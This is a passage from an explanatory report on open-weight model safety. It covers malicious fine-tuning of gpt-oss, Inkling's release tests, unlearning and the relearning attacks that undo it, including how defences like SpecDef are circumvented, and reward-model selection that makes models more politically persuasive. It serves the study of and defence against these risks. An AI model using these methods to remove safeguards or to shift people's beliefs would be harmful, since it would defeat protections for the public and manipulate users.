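The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in both fields. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

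| Test | Expert baseline (per cent) | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological risk | 20 | Above the baseline | Lower |
| Specialist know-how, multiple choice | 63 for a strong expert, 80 for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point higher |
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54 | Below the baseline | Lower |
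| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36 | Below the baseline | Lower |
| Professional-level security puzzles | None | Slightly above the original model, within the margin of error | Three points lower |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None | 0 per cent without hints | The same |

The one-point lead over o3 was measured on a near-final version of the model. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 led on that test too.

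Most of the improvement in biology came from the browser and from the model no longer refusing. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, so the rise from zero to above the expert baseline came largely from removing those refusals. Refusals were not the obstacle to finding mistakes in procedures, and the model still scored below the experts on that task after extra training aimed at it.

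The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on the puzzles barely helped either. The model still misjudged how long things would take, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, which are general failings that training in one field did not fix. Several other methods improved its performance by at most four percentage points. Repeated attempts might eventually work, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code in private could perhaps make that many attempts, but on a live system they would risk discovery.

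The small gains from malicious fine-tuning are weaker evidence about other models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning before release, which probably achieved many of the improvements that this kind of training can produce. An adversary would have more room to improve a model that had been trained less thoroughly.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the model with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, though often by a small margin. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on specialist know-how and was slightly ahead of DeepSeek on published procedures. Its only statistically clear lead was on unpublished procedures. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to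 five points more than DeepSeek with a browser. None of the rival models had gone through malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison overstates how much gpt-oss added and doesn't show how dangerous the rivals could become.

### How the result entered the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either field, even after training with some of the best methods available. The company also decided that the release would not significantly advance what people could do in biology with open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

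The answer to the second question depended partly on timing, and gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step a few weeks earlier. OpenAI at first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found generally weaker than the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out during the work. It then concluded that these two were capable enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art.

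Outside experts reviewed the method but did not repeat the training, and OpenAI later cited cost as the reason. The experts made 22 recommendations, 17 of which came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22. METR (2025) stresses that its task was narrow, because OpenAI accepted only proposals it could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says that OpenAI's review of the account did not change its conclusions, though one reference to a confidential draft was removed.

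### From an acceptable worst case to a safe release

Wallace and colleagues present their study as one input to a wider judgement and do not claim to have shown that release was safe. Their result would support that conclusion only if they came close to the true worst case, the "High" threshold is set in the right place, and both of these remain true while the model is in circulation.

OpenAI probably put more effort into malicious fine-tuning than most real adversaries would. It used its own reinforcement learning methods, which few outsiders could match, and assumed the adversary had a generous budget. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on high-end chips, which would cost about 4.2 million dollars at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. The adversary could therefore have nearly as much to spend on altering the model as OpenAI spent on computing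 to train it. Lack of skill would be a bigger obstacle for such an adversary than lack of money.

But failing to find more capability doesn't prove there is none. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have fallen short. Their training data were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and their tools were basic. They also did not try further pre-training, which might have given the model knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. They have some evidence that this wouldn't bring quick gains, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the share of some biology texts in gpt-oss's training. This evidence is indirect, though, and they still say further pre-training could raise the model's maximum capability.

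The test also did not cover every plausible adversary. OpenAI's assumptions excluded a case METR describes, in which a biology start-up retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and publishes the result. Everyone else could then start from the improved version. With open weights, the relevant worst case is what people can do by successively building on each other's work, which no single training run can estimate.

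OpenAI's threshold for "High" is hard for outsiders to examine. When METR asked what would make a model "High", OpenAI answered that it judges the evidence as a whole. When METR asked again, the company said that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. By METR's account, o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fell short only on finding mistakes in published procedures. OpenAI then added the test with unpublished procedures, which o3 also failed. The finding that gpt-oss was below "High" thus depends heavily on one kind of skill, practical troubleshooting. That may well be the right skill to look at, since it is where a novice would be most likely to get stuck, but nobody outside the company can check how much weight OpenAI gave it.

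The scores date from August 2025, but the parameters will be available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Later adversaries can apply better training methods, better tools and cheaper computing to the same model. They have little reason to do so, however, once they can download a stronger one. This is already true of gpt-oss, which has long since fallen behind. Whatever its release added to the danger in 2025, it adds much less now.

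Every developer can make the same argument, so risk can accumulate across releases. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher on some dangerous task than the previous best, a difference its developer can fairly call marginal. After ten releases the best score has risen by thirty points, though no single release looked reckless. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk a release adds. They still gave the added risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company couldn't intervene after releasing the model. That seems at least as good a reason to give more weight to absolute risk. In 2025 the two standards happened to lead to the same conclusion, because o3 was still below OpenAI's "High" threshold. They were already close to diverging, since OpenAI had begun to treat its ChatGPT agent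 as "High" in biology the month before it released gpt-oss.

### Inkling, a year later

The nearest successor to the gpt-oss test came from Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, which released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company does not present Inkling as the strongest model available and is betting that businesses want one they can customize. Inkling is meant for people outside the company to train further.

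Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test. The company's staff tested Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small for a broad range of harms, including weapons and cyberattacks. Four outside organizations looked for ordinary misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous capabilities, and behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

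Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study of Inkling seems to have been much narrower than OpenAI's. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", meant to show what the model could do without its safeguards. The company describes no training to add dangerous abilities, so it measured what Inkling could already do and left open what someone could teach it. This is a larger gap for Inkling than it would have been for gpt-oss, because Inkling accepts images and sound. OpenAI could point out that gpt-oss handled only text and would therefore be of limited use for laboratory work that depends on seeing things. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's image and sound input, or the ease of customizing the model, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

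Inkling's published safety scores mostly measure how the released version behaves. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety benchmark, it scored 78 per cent, compared with 36 to 78 for five other open-weight models and 96 for the closed Claude Fable 5. As Wallace and colleagues pointed out, such scores no longer apply once someone has retrained the model. The card gives no scores for the variants without refusals. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, remarked that the card was much shorter than he expected from American laboratories.

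The standard had also changed. OpenAI asked both whether its model was below "High" and whether it went beyond other open-weight models. Thinking Machines says its decisions "primarily addressed" the second question. It acknowledges that staying behind the most dangerous open-weight models is not sufficient, but its stated conclusion is still a comparison with them. Inkling could therefore have passed even if those models were already too dangerous.

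For more capable models, the company proposes to widen access in stages. A small group would first use a model on the company's servers, and then the public would use it there under monitoring. Selected defenders and researchers could also train it through Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. Tinker gives users more scope for misuse than a chatbot does, but the company can watch what they do and cut off their access. The company would publish the parameters last, and only if the evidence from the earlier stages supported it. Before then, defenders could repair the weaknesses that the model helped them find.

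The plan deals with irreversibility better than a single test before launch can, because most of its steps can be undone. It doesn't yet specify what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would halt the process, and Thinking Machines has promised a more detailed version. The company didn't release Inkling this way, since the model's parameters were available from the first day. It did hold back Inkling-Small for about two weeks until testing was complete, then reached the same conclusion about it. Inkling-Small has less than a third of Inkling's parameters, so an adversary would need far less hardware to retrain it, yet it scored slightly higher on several tests of programming and reasoning.

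### Where open-weight models stand now

No other developer appears to have published a test in 2026 in which it trained its own open-weight model for maximum dangerous capability. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their risks by skipping such tests. According to the essay, only OpenAI has committed to running them, and there is limited evidence that it has followed through. The gpt-oss study is one clear case in which it did.

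Meanwhile, the models available for download have improved greatly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the typical gap at about four months in September and reported that the US government had recently debated banning open models and decided against it.

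The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in some of the fields that matter most here. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on a cybersecurity index kept by the research group Epoch AI. In tests that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra by 78 to 71 per cent on software engineering but lost by 36 to 68 per cent on scientific tasks. A general index therefore doesn't reliably show how close open-weight models are to a dangerous threshold.

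Even the longer lag, six or seven months, is short. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and browser, and written working exploits without human guidance. With that lag, open-weight models would reach the same level by October or November. This doesn't show that any open-weight model can now do the same, but the fact that every model scored zero on the network exercises in 2025 is no longer very reassuring.

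If a future model reached "High" after malicious fine-tuning, the test would give its developer a reason not to publish the parameters, but wouldn't show how to make them safe to publish. Refusals wouldn't help, and the tamper-resistant safeguards that Hossain and colleagues tested failed under determined training. Thinking Machines hopes instead to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, by choosing the pre-training text more carefully or by later training, so that retraining would bring out fewer dangerous abilities. It cites early evidence that this can leave unrelated abilities intact, but calls the approach an open research question. A model that reasons well may work out what its developer removed, and much dangerous technical knowledge is hard to distinguish from ordinary technical knowledge.

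## Unlearning dangerous knowledge and bringing it back

Removing a model's refusals would matter less if the model had no dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes its other uses, mainly deleting copyrighted text and deleting personal data, which European privacy law can require. The thorough method is to remove the material from the training text and retrain the model from scratch, but that costs far too much for a large model. Unlearning is meant to get the same result from a short extra training run.

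### How researchers score forgetting

An unlearning method usually needs two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set represents everything it should keep. Training raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping its error on the retain set low, and the trainer chooses how much weight to give each.

Researchers commonly measure the unlearning of dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) used 1,273 of its multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so ideal unlearning would bring a model's WMDP score down to about that level and leave its scores in other subjects unchanged. Some studies instead report "unlearning effectiveness", which is one minus the accuracy, so complete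 forgetting gives about 0.75 rather than 1. The benchmark is only a proxy, because a model that picks the right answers about a pathogen may still be of little use in a laboratory.

### From DPO to negative preference optimization

To use DPO for unlearning, a trainer marks the model's original answer as rejected and a reply such as "I don't know" as preferred. This is refusal training applied to a particular subject. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that this method changes which answer the model prefers but does not directly remove the parameters associated with a fact.

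Negative preference optimization (NPO) does without the preferred answer. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) derives it by deleting the terms for a from the DPO loss, which leaves only a penalty on b. For each answer in the forget set, NPO minimizes

loss = −(2/β) × log σ( −β log( p(b | x) / q(b | x) ) )

As in DPO, p is the probability that the model in training gives to answer b after prompt x, q is the probability that the reference model gives it, and σ is the logistic function. The reference model here is the model before unlearning. The number β controls how soon the training updates shrink, and the factor 2/β only rescales the loss.

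Writing R for the ratio p(b | x) / q(b | x) turns the loss into

loss = (2/β) × log( 1 + R^β )

R is 1 at the start, and the loss falls as R approaches zero. An older method, gradient ascent, minimizes log p(b | x). It pushes the answer down equally hard however improbable the answer has become, and often ruins the model. NPO's push is 2R^β / (1 + R^β) times as strong as gradient ascent's, so the two are equal at the start. With β set to 1, this ratio falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. As β approaches zero, the ratio stays at 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. According to Li and colleagues, the inventors of NPO proved that it moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

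Newer methods use GRPO. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) gives an answer a reward of 1 if it mentions nothing on a list of forbidden terms and 0 otherwise. On a benchmark of real-world knowledge, the method scored 11 per cent for unlearning effectiveness and preserved 98 per cent of the model's usefulness elsewhere. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) can also use GRPO, and rewards a model for refusing questions about, say, Stephen King while still answering similar ones about J. K. Rowling. Part of the reward depends on naming the forbidden subject in the refusal, so the model must still recognize it.

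### Suppressed or gone

A model that scores 25 per cent on WMDP may have lost the facts, or it may still hold them but no longer give them as answers. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of removal: the model stops expressing the knowledge, its internal traces of the knowledge weaken, or it becomes equivalent to a model that never saw the forget set. They argue that only the third is an adequate defence for hazardous knowledge, and that none of the three families of methods they reviewed achieves it.

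Relearning helps show whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only suppressed it. A researcher briefly trains the unlearned model on material about the forgotten subject and checks how much of the knowledge returns. A quick return suggests that the knowledge was still in the model, but the extra training may also have taught it the facts again.

A stricter test divides the forgotten facts into two parts that reveal as little as possible about each other. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn both parts, retrained it on one (80 per cent of the facts) and tested it on the other. The retraining data should not reveal the tested facts, so any large improvement must come mainly from knowledge still stored in the parameters.

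They applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B, which originally scored 57.6 per cent on their selection of WMDP's cybersecurity questions. One method they tried, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses no preferences. It pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern whenever the model reads text from the forget set. RMU lowered the score to 28.7 per cent, and relearning raised it to 54.6, undoing nine-tenths of the loss. In biology, RMU lowered the score from 64.0 to 26.7 per cent, and relearning raised it to 49.8, undoing about three-fifths of the loss. Most of what RMU seemed to have removed was therefore still in the model. We can't tell from this test whether the rest was gone or only harder to reach.

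### How much came back

NPO has done little better. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) used it in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* to make the open-weight model Zephyr 7B unlearn WMDP's biology material. Unlearning effectiveness was 0.74, an accuracy of 26 per cent, which is about chance. After three passes of relearning, effectiveness had fallen to 0.49. In a separate series that varied the amount of data, it fell to 0.37 with 60 examples, an accuracy of 63 per cent. Ataee and Triantafillou measured the original Zephyr's accuracy at 64.5 per cent. The two studies may not be exactly comparable, but on these figures 60 examples restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

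In the relearning step, Ataee and Triantafillou trained every unlearned model for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.8 per cent in biology and 65.7 per cent in general subjects unrelated to the forget set.

| Unlearning method | Biology after unlearning (per cent) | Biology after relearning (per cent) | General subjects after unlearning (per cent) |
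|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 61.4 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 64.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 |

Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, the RMU model regained 27 percentage points, the NPO model 16 and the DPO model 6. DPO had lowered the score by only about five points, so its small gain is not evidence that it is more durable. In biology, the models unlearned with RMU, its adaptive variant, NPO and DPO all ended within about a point of the original model's score. Fifty documents are unlikely to contain the answers to most of 1,273 questions, so these results also suggest that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it.

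The model unlearned by gradient ascent regained nothing, but it also scored close to chance in every other subject. It resisted relearning only because unlearning had left it hardly able to function. Two other methods did similar damage. Three more models regained nothing because unlearning had barely changed them. On the larger Qwen3 32B, most methods left the biology score unchanged or slightly higher, so the small recoveries there mean very little. A recovery figure is informative only alongside the model's scores before and after unlearning and its general ability.

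Unlearning also affected harmless knowledge related to the dangerous material. On a small set of ordinary computer-security questions, RMU lowered Llama's score from 75 per cent to 50, and relearning from the forget set brought it back to 75. RMU seems to have suppressed the harmless knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge, and relearning seems to have restored both.

All these results depend on the strength of the attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the removed knowledge eventually returns with every method it examined, though how long this takes varies. It also compared five optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters, and found that three recovered too little knowledge to count as an attack. A defence may therefore look strong because it was tested with a weak attack.

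### Why relearning is so cheap

Xiao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's internal activity. When a model processes text from the forget set, its activity varies a lot along a few directions shared by many texts, and only slightly along the others. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes activity along the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90 per cent of that change. Activity along the minor directions recovers much less.

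Their simplified mathematical model gives the share of the change that relearning undoes along a given direction as roughly

1 − exp( −c × v × T )

where v is the variance of the activity along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose that relearning has undone 90 per cent of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps would undo about 2 per cent. Ordinary unlearning is thus concentrated exactly where an attacker can reverse it most cheaply.

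This suggests confining unlearning to the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues added this restriction to RMU, but the cybersecurity score after relearning fell only from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent. The restriction helped more when combined with an earlier technique that filters the dominant directions out of each training update. After unlearning with a method that disrupts the layers thought to store facts, relearning raised the score to 55.8 per cent. Adding the earlier technique cut this to 37.2 per cent, and adding the restriction as well cut it to 31.6, with almost no loss of general knowledge. This is the best result among these studies for unlearning that leaves a model usable, though most of the improvement came from the earlier technique. The calculation also implies that a longer attack would recover more.

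### Preference training as a way back

The relearning attacks described so far all used supervised fine-tuning on text about the unlearned subject. The use of preference methods to remove knowledge is better documented than their use to restore it.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) comes closest to an exception, but it is about planting knowledge in a model rather than restoring it. The attackers are ordinary users who can influence the model only by giving feedback on its answers. The developer then uses this feedback for preference training. The main experiments used KTO, a relative of DPO. To check whether the weakness was specific to KTO, the researchers repeated the attack with DPO and found comparable effects. After DPO, the planted content appeared in 5 per cent of open-ended answers, and general ability did not measurably change. If preference training can put a fact into a model, it could plausibly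 restore one, but the experiment did not involve an unlearned model.

Attackers also have a practical reason to choose imitation over reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives, and the model may almost never give a thoroughly suppressed fact. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the text to imitate, and a few dozen documents have been enough to bring knowledge back.

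Some unlearning methods, such as DPO and the one used for questions about Stephen King, train the model to refuse. With these methods, the difference between relearning and safety removal is less clear. The refusals they train may be as fragile as the safety refusals that Russinovich and colleagues removed with a single request, but their experiment didn't test that.

### Flatter minima

Defences against relearning are often designed around the loss, the error that an attacker's training tries to reduce. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) searches for parameter settings where small changes barely affect the unlearning loss, so that the forgetting survives those changes.

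Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared NPO with and without SAM on Llama 3.1 8B. They retrained the models at five learning rates and counted the steps each needed to reach 60 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. At the lowest rate, neither model reached the target within 510 steps. At the other four, plain NPO took 40 to 66 steps and NPO with SAM took 43 to 73, so the flatter minimum added very little resistance. The original model needed 10 to 30 steps at those four rates. It started at only 48 per cent in this set-up, so the unlearned models had to learn something new as well as recover lost knowledge to reach the target.

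Nguyen and colleagues flatten a different loss, the attacker's own, so that a small step gains the attacker almost nothing. They also make its curvature very uneven, so no single step size works well in every direction. Under the relearning attack that cut plain NPO's effectiveness from 0.74 to 0.49, NPO with this defence stayed at 0.74. When the attack used 60 examples, it fell only to 0.64, compared with 0.37 for plain NPO.

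Those attacks were short. In a separate test, the researchers protected Llama 2 7B in a similar way and trained it on harmful answers for longer. The model gave harmful replies to 1 per cent of test questions after five passes over the data, 27 per cent after twenty and 50 per cent after fifty. Larger training steps also weakened the protection. This fits Rosati and colleagues' general objection to flattening, which is that it lets an attacker safely take bigger steps. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their defence slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

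### What training resistance can guarantee

Rosati and colleagues ask whether any defence of this kind could do more than slow an attacker down. They treat training resistance as a problem of convergence rate, that is, of how many steps training needs to reach its goal. A standard worst-case result for gradient descent makes this number grow with

( L × D / ε )²

where L is the greatest curvature of the loss, D is the distance between the released parameters and those the attacker wants, and ε is how precisely the attacker needs to reach them. The attacker chooses ε. The defender can't do much about D, because a pre-trained model is already close to the settings for most tasks. Nor can the defender rely on trapping the attacker in a hollow partway down, since such traps are rare in large networks, hard to construct and possible to escape. That leaves L. When curvature is high, a large step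 overshoots and wrecks the model, while a step small enough to be safe achieves almost nothing.

Their defence, SpecDef, greatly increases the curvature by magnifying some of the numbers inside selected layers. Extra layers cancel the effect on the model's output. The researchers applied SpecDef to a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already unlearned WMDP's biology material. When the magnification was strong enough, every relearning run at all five training speeds broke the model before it recovered the knowledge. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by a point or less.

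They then prove that an informed attacker can get round SpecDef and a broad class of similar defences. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network, a defender can raise curvature without limit and leave the model's behaviour unchanged only by altering the weight matrices, the tables of numbers that make up each layer. An attacker can spread the resulting distortion over more layers. If M is the largest factor by which any layer stretches its input, a network with up to k times as many layers can produce the same outputs with a largest factor of M^(1/k).

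Suppose the distortion M is 10,000. An attacker can bring the factor down to 10 by using four times as many layers. If the defender squares the distortion, to 100 million, the attacker needs eight times as many layers to reach 10. The defender therefore has to increase the distortion far faster than the attacker has to add layers. In an experiment on a single distorted layer, relearning failed until the researchers had added enough layers, and then worked within a few steps.

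The guarantees such a defence can offer depend on whom it has to stop. Rosati and colleagues separate a "safety regime", with no determined adversary, from a "security regime", with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. In the safety regime, SpecDef provably slows standard training, which could prevent accidental misuse and protect a developer from some liability. In the security regime, it forces attackers who understand it to use more compute. A few times the usual cost of fine-tuning is a trivial sum for a model with 8 billion parameters, but it might deter some people from attacking the largest models.

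SpecDef slows every kind of training, so it would also hinder a company that wanted to adapt the model to its own business. Thinking Machines released Inkling for others to customize, so using SpecDef on a model like it would defeat the purpose of the release.

The theorem covers defences that work by slowing training. It does not rule out a method that really removes the knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future work should look for defences that don't depend on the convergence rate.

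### Leaving the knowledge out

The most direct alternative to unlearning is to filter dangerous material out of the text before pre-training. A well-filtered model never learns the material, whereas unlearning requires finding and removing knowledge already spread across billions of parameters. A censor can filter training text the same way.

Rosati and colleagues included one such model, from a project called Deep Ignorance, in their relearning tests. Before any attack it looked worse than the unlearned models, scoring 41 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, while most of the unlearned models scored between 20 and 34. But it resisted relearning for much longer. At one training speed, nine unlearned or otherwise defended versions of Llama reached 60 per cent within 23 to 70 steps, while the filtered model was only at 48 per cent after 510. At a faster speed it reached 60 per cent after about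 126 steps, compared with 20 to 66 for the others. A low score straight after unlearning therefore does not reliably show how well a model will resist retraining.

Filtering may not explain all of this advantage. The filtered model wasn't a version of Llama, and the unfiltered model from the same project also failed to learn at the slower speeds tested. A fairer test would compare the filtered model with that unfiltered one, giving both the same documents.

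Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive part of training. A developer who later discovers that the filter missed something must start again or use unlearning, and one who filters too much may remove useful biology knowledge as well. Filtering doesn't stop anyone from adding the missing material later, as the 126 steps show. But the attacker then has to find documents that contain the knowledge, whereas a model whose knowledge was only suppressed needs just enough text to bring it back.

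## Training models to change people's minds

To measure persuasion, researchers have to ask people what they think, let them talk to the model, and then ask them again. No set of test questions for the model can measure its effect on a reader, though they can test for refusals, dangerous skills and unlearned facts, which all concern what a model will tell a user who asks.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained models to change people's minds in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study covering 19 models and 707 political issues in Britain. Several of them, including Hackenburg, work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. The paper reports 76,977 participants in three experiments, but 42,357 individuals, because many people took part more than once.

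Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a written conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the same statements again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards, in percentage points.

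### A reward model for belief change

The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, a technique from RLHF. Reward models usually learn which answers people prefer, but the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far.

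At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least a dozen candidate replies. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. The persuading model was not trained with reinforcement learning, and its parameters did not change.

Choosing among candidates has some of the same effect as RLHF, because participants see high-scoring replies more often. Like RLHF, it is limited to what the model already writes. A reply that the model writes once in a hundred attempts has about an 11 per cent chance of being among twelve candidates, so the participant can't see it more often than that, however highly the reward model scores it.

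A standard result about picking the best of several draws shows what the gain depends on. If the effects of the candidate replies follow a bell curve, choosing among twelve improves the average reply by about

1.63 × r × s

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and r is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores. Twenty candidates raise the factor only to 1.87. A more accurate reward model or more varied candidates would therefore help more than a longer list.

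### What each method added

On the two open-weight models in the second experiment, the reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers couldn't fine-tune most of the closed models, so they tested only the reward model on those. The figures for closed models in this table come from the third experiment.

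| Effect on opinion (points) | No persuasion training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | Not tested | 8.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | Not tested | 12.7 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | Not tested | 11.8 | Not tested |
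| Grok-3 | 9.1 | Not tested | 9.7 | Not tested |

The average gain on closed models was 0.63 points over both experiments. It was −0.08 in the second experiment and 0.80 in the third, but the second experiment's estimate had a margin of error of about one point either way, so the two results don't contradict each other. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that closed models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. Less variety corresponds to a smaller s in the formula above.

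The paper doesn't explain why imitation failed. One likely reason is that a conversation can change someone's opinion a lot because that person was easy to persuade. A model that imitates such conversations learns from these easy cases as well as from skilful persuasion. The reward model compares replies to the same person at the same point in a conversation, so differences between people can't affect its choice.

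According to the study's abstract, training methods increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". This matches the relative gain for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that improved most. With the reward model, its effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points, a gain of about three points on a 100-point scale. The same calculation gives about 32 per cent for the two open-weight models together and about 6 per cent for the closed models.

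The 8-billion-parameter Llama was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a reward model chose its replies. The gain came from the reward model, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, which is large and proprietary. Fine-tuning Llama itself achieved almost nothing. It is therefore misleading for Hackenburg to say, in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

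This matters for the researchers' warning that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. Such people would need their own scorer and conversations with measured changes of opinion. The researchers did not test whether a small open-weight model could do the scoring. They have not published their raw logs, for privacy reasons, so an outsider would have to recruit thousands of people to collect new data. On the other hand, the method may be able to persuade more effectively than it did in the study. The reward model chose only among replies written under one persuasion strategy at a time, and choosing across strategies would have given it more variety.

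### Size, personalization and facts

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among the closed models, whose developers had trained them further in different ways.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers believe the two are equally large. That difference is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power, and larger than the gain from adding the reward model to any model in the study. OpenAI keeps its training methods secret, so outsiders can't tell what caused the increase or whether anyone intended it. Ordinary training to improve the chatbot may have increased persuasiveness more than training aimed at persuasion did.

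Personalization had the smallest effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's opening opinion and the reasons for it. In other conditions, they also used age, gender, education, party and other details to train the models and choose replies. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no version added a full point. This is evidence against a common fear about political "microtargeting", at least for conversations where the model can already respond to what the person writes.

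The instructions mattered more. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling the model to offer facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.34 points from telling it only to be persuasive. Storytelling made no difference, and two techniques from the literature on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction. Appealing to the person's moral values lowered the effect by 0.8 points, and drawing out the person's views before arguing lowered it by 1.5.

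Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion between all their conditions. It seems to explain less of the reward model's success. On the open-weight models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. That rate comes from comparing strategies and may not apply exactly to the reward model, but the reward model was probably also selecting for something other than the number of claims.

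### The cost in accuracy

The researchers had another version of GPT-4o, with web search, rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the claims from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 per cent of the claims did. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84.

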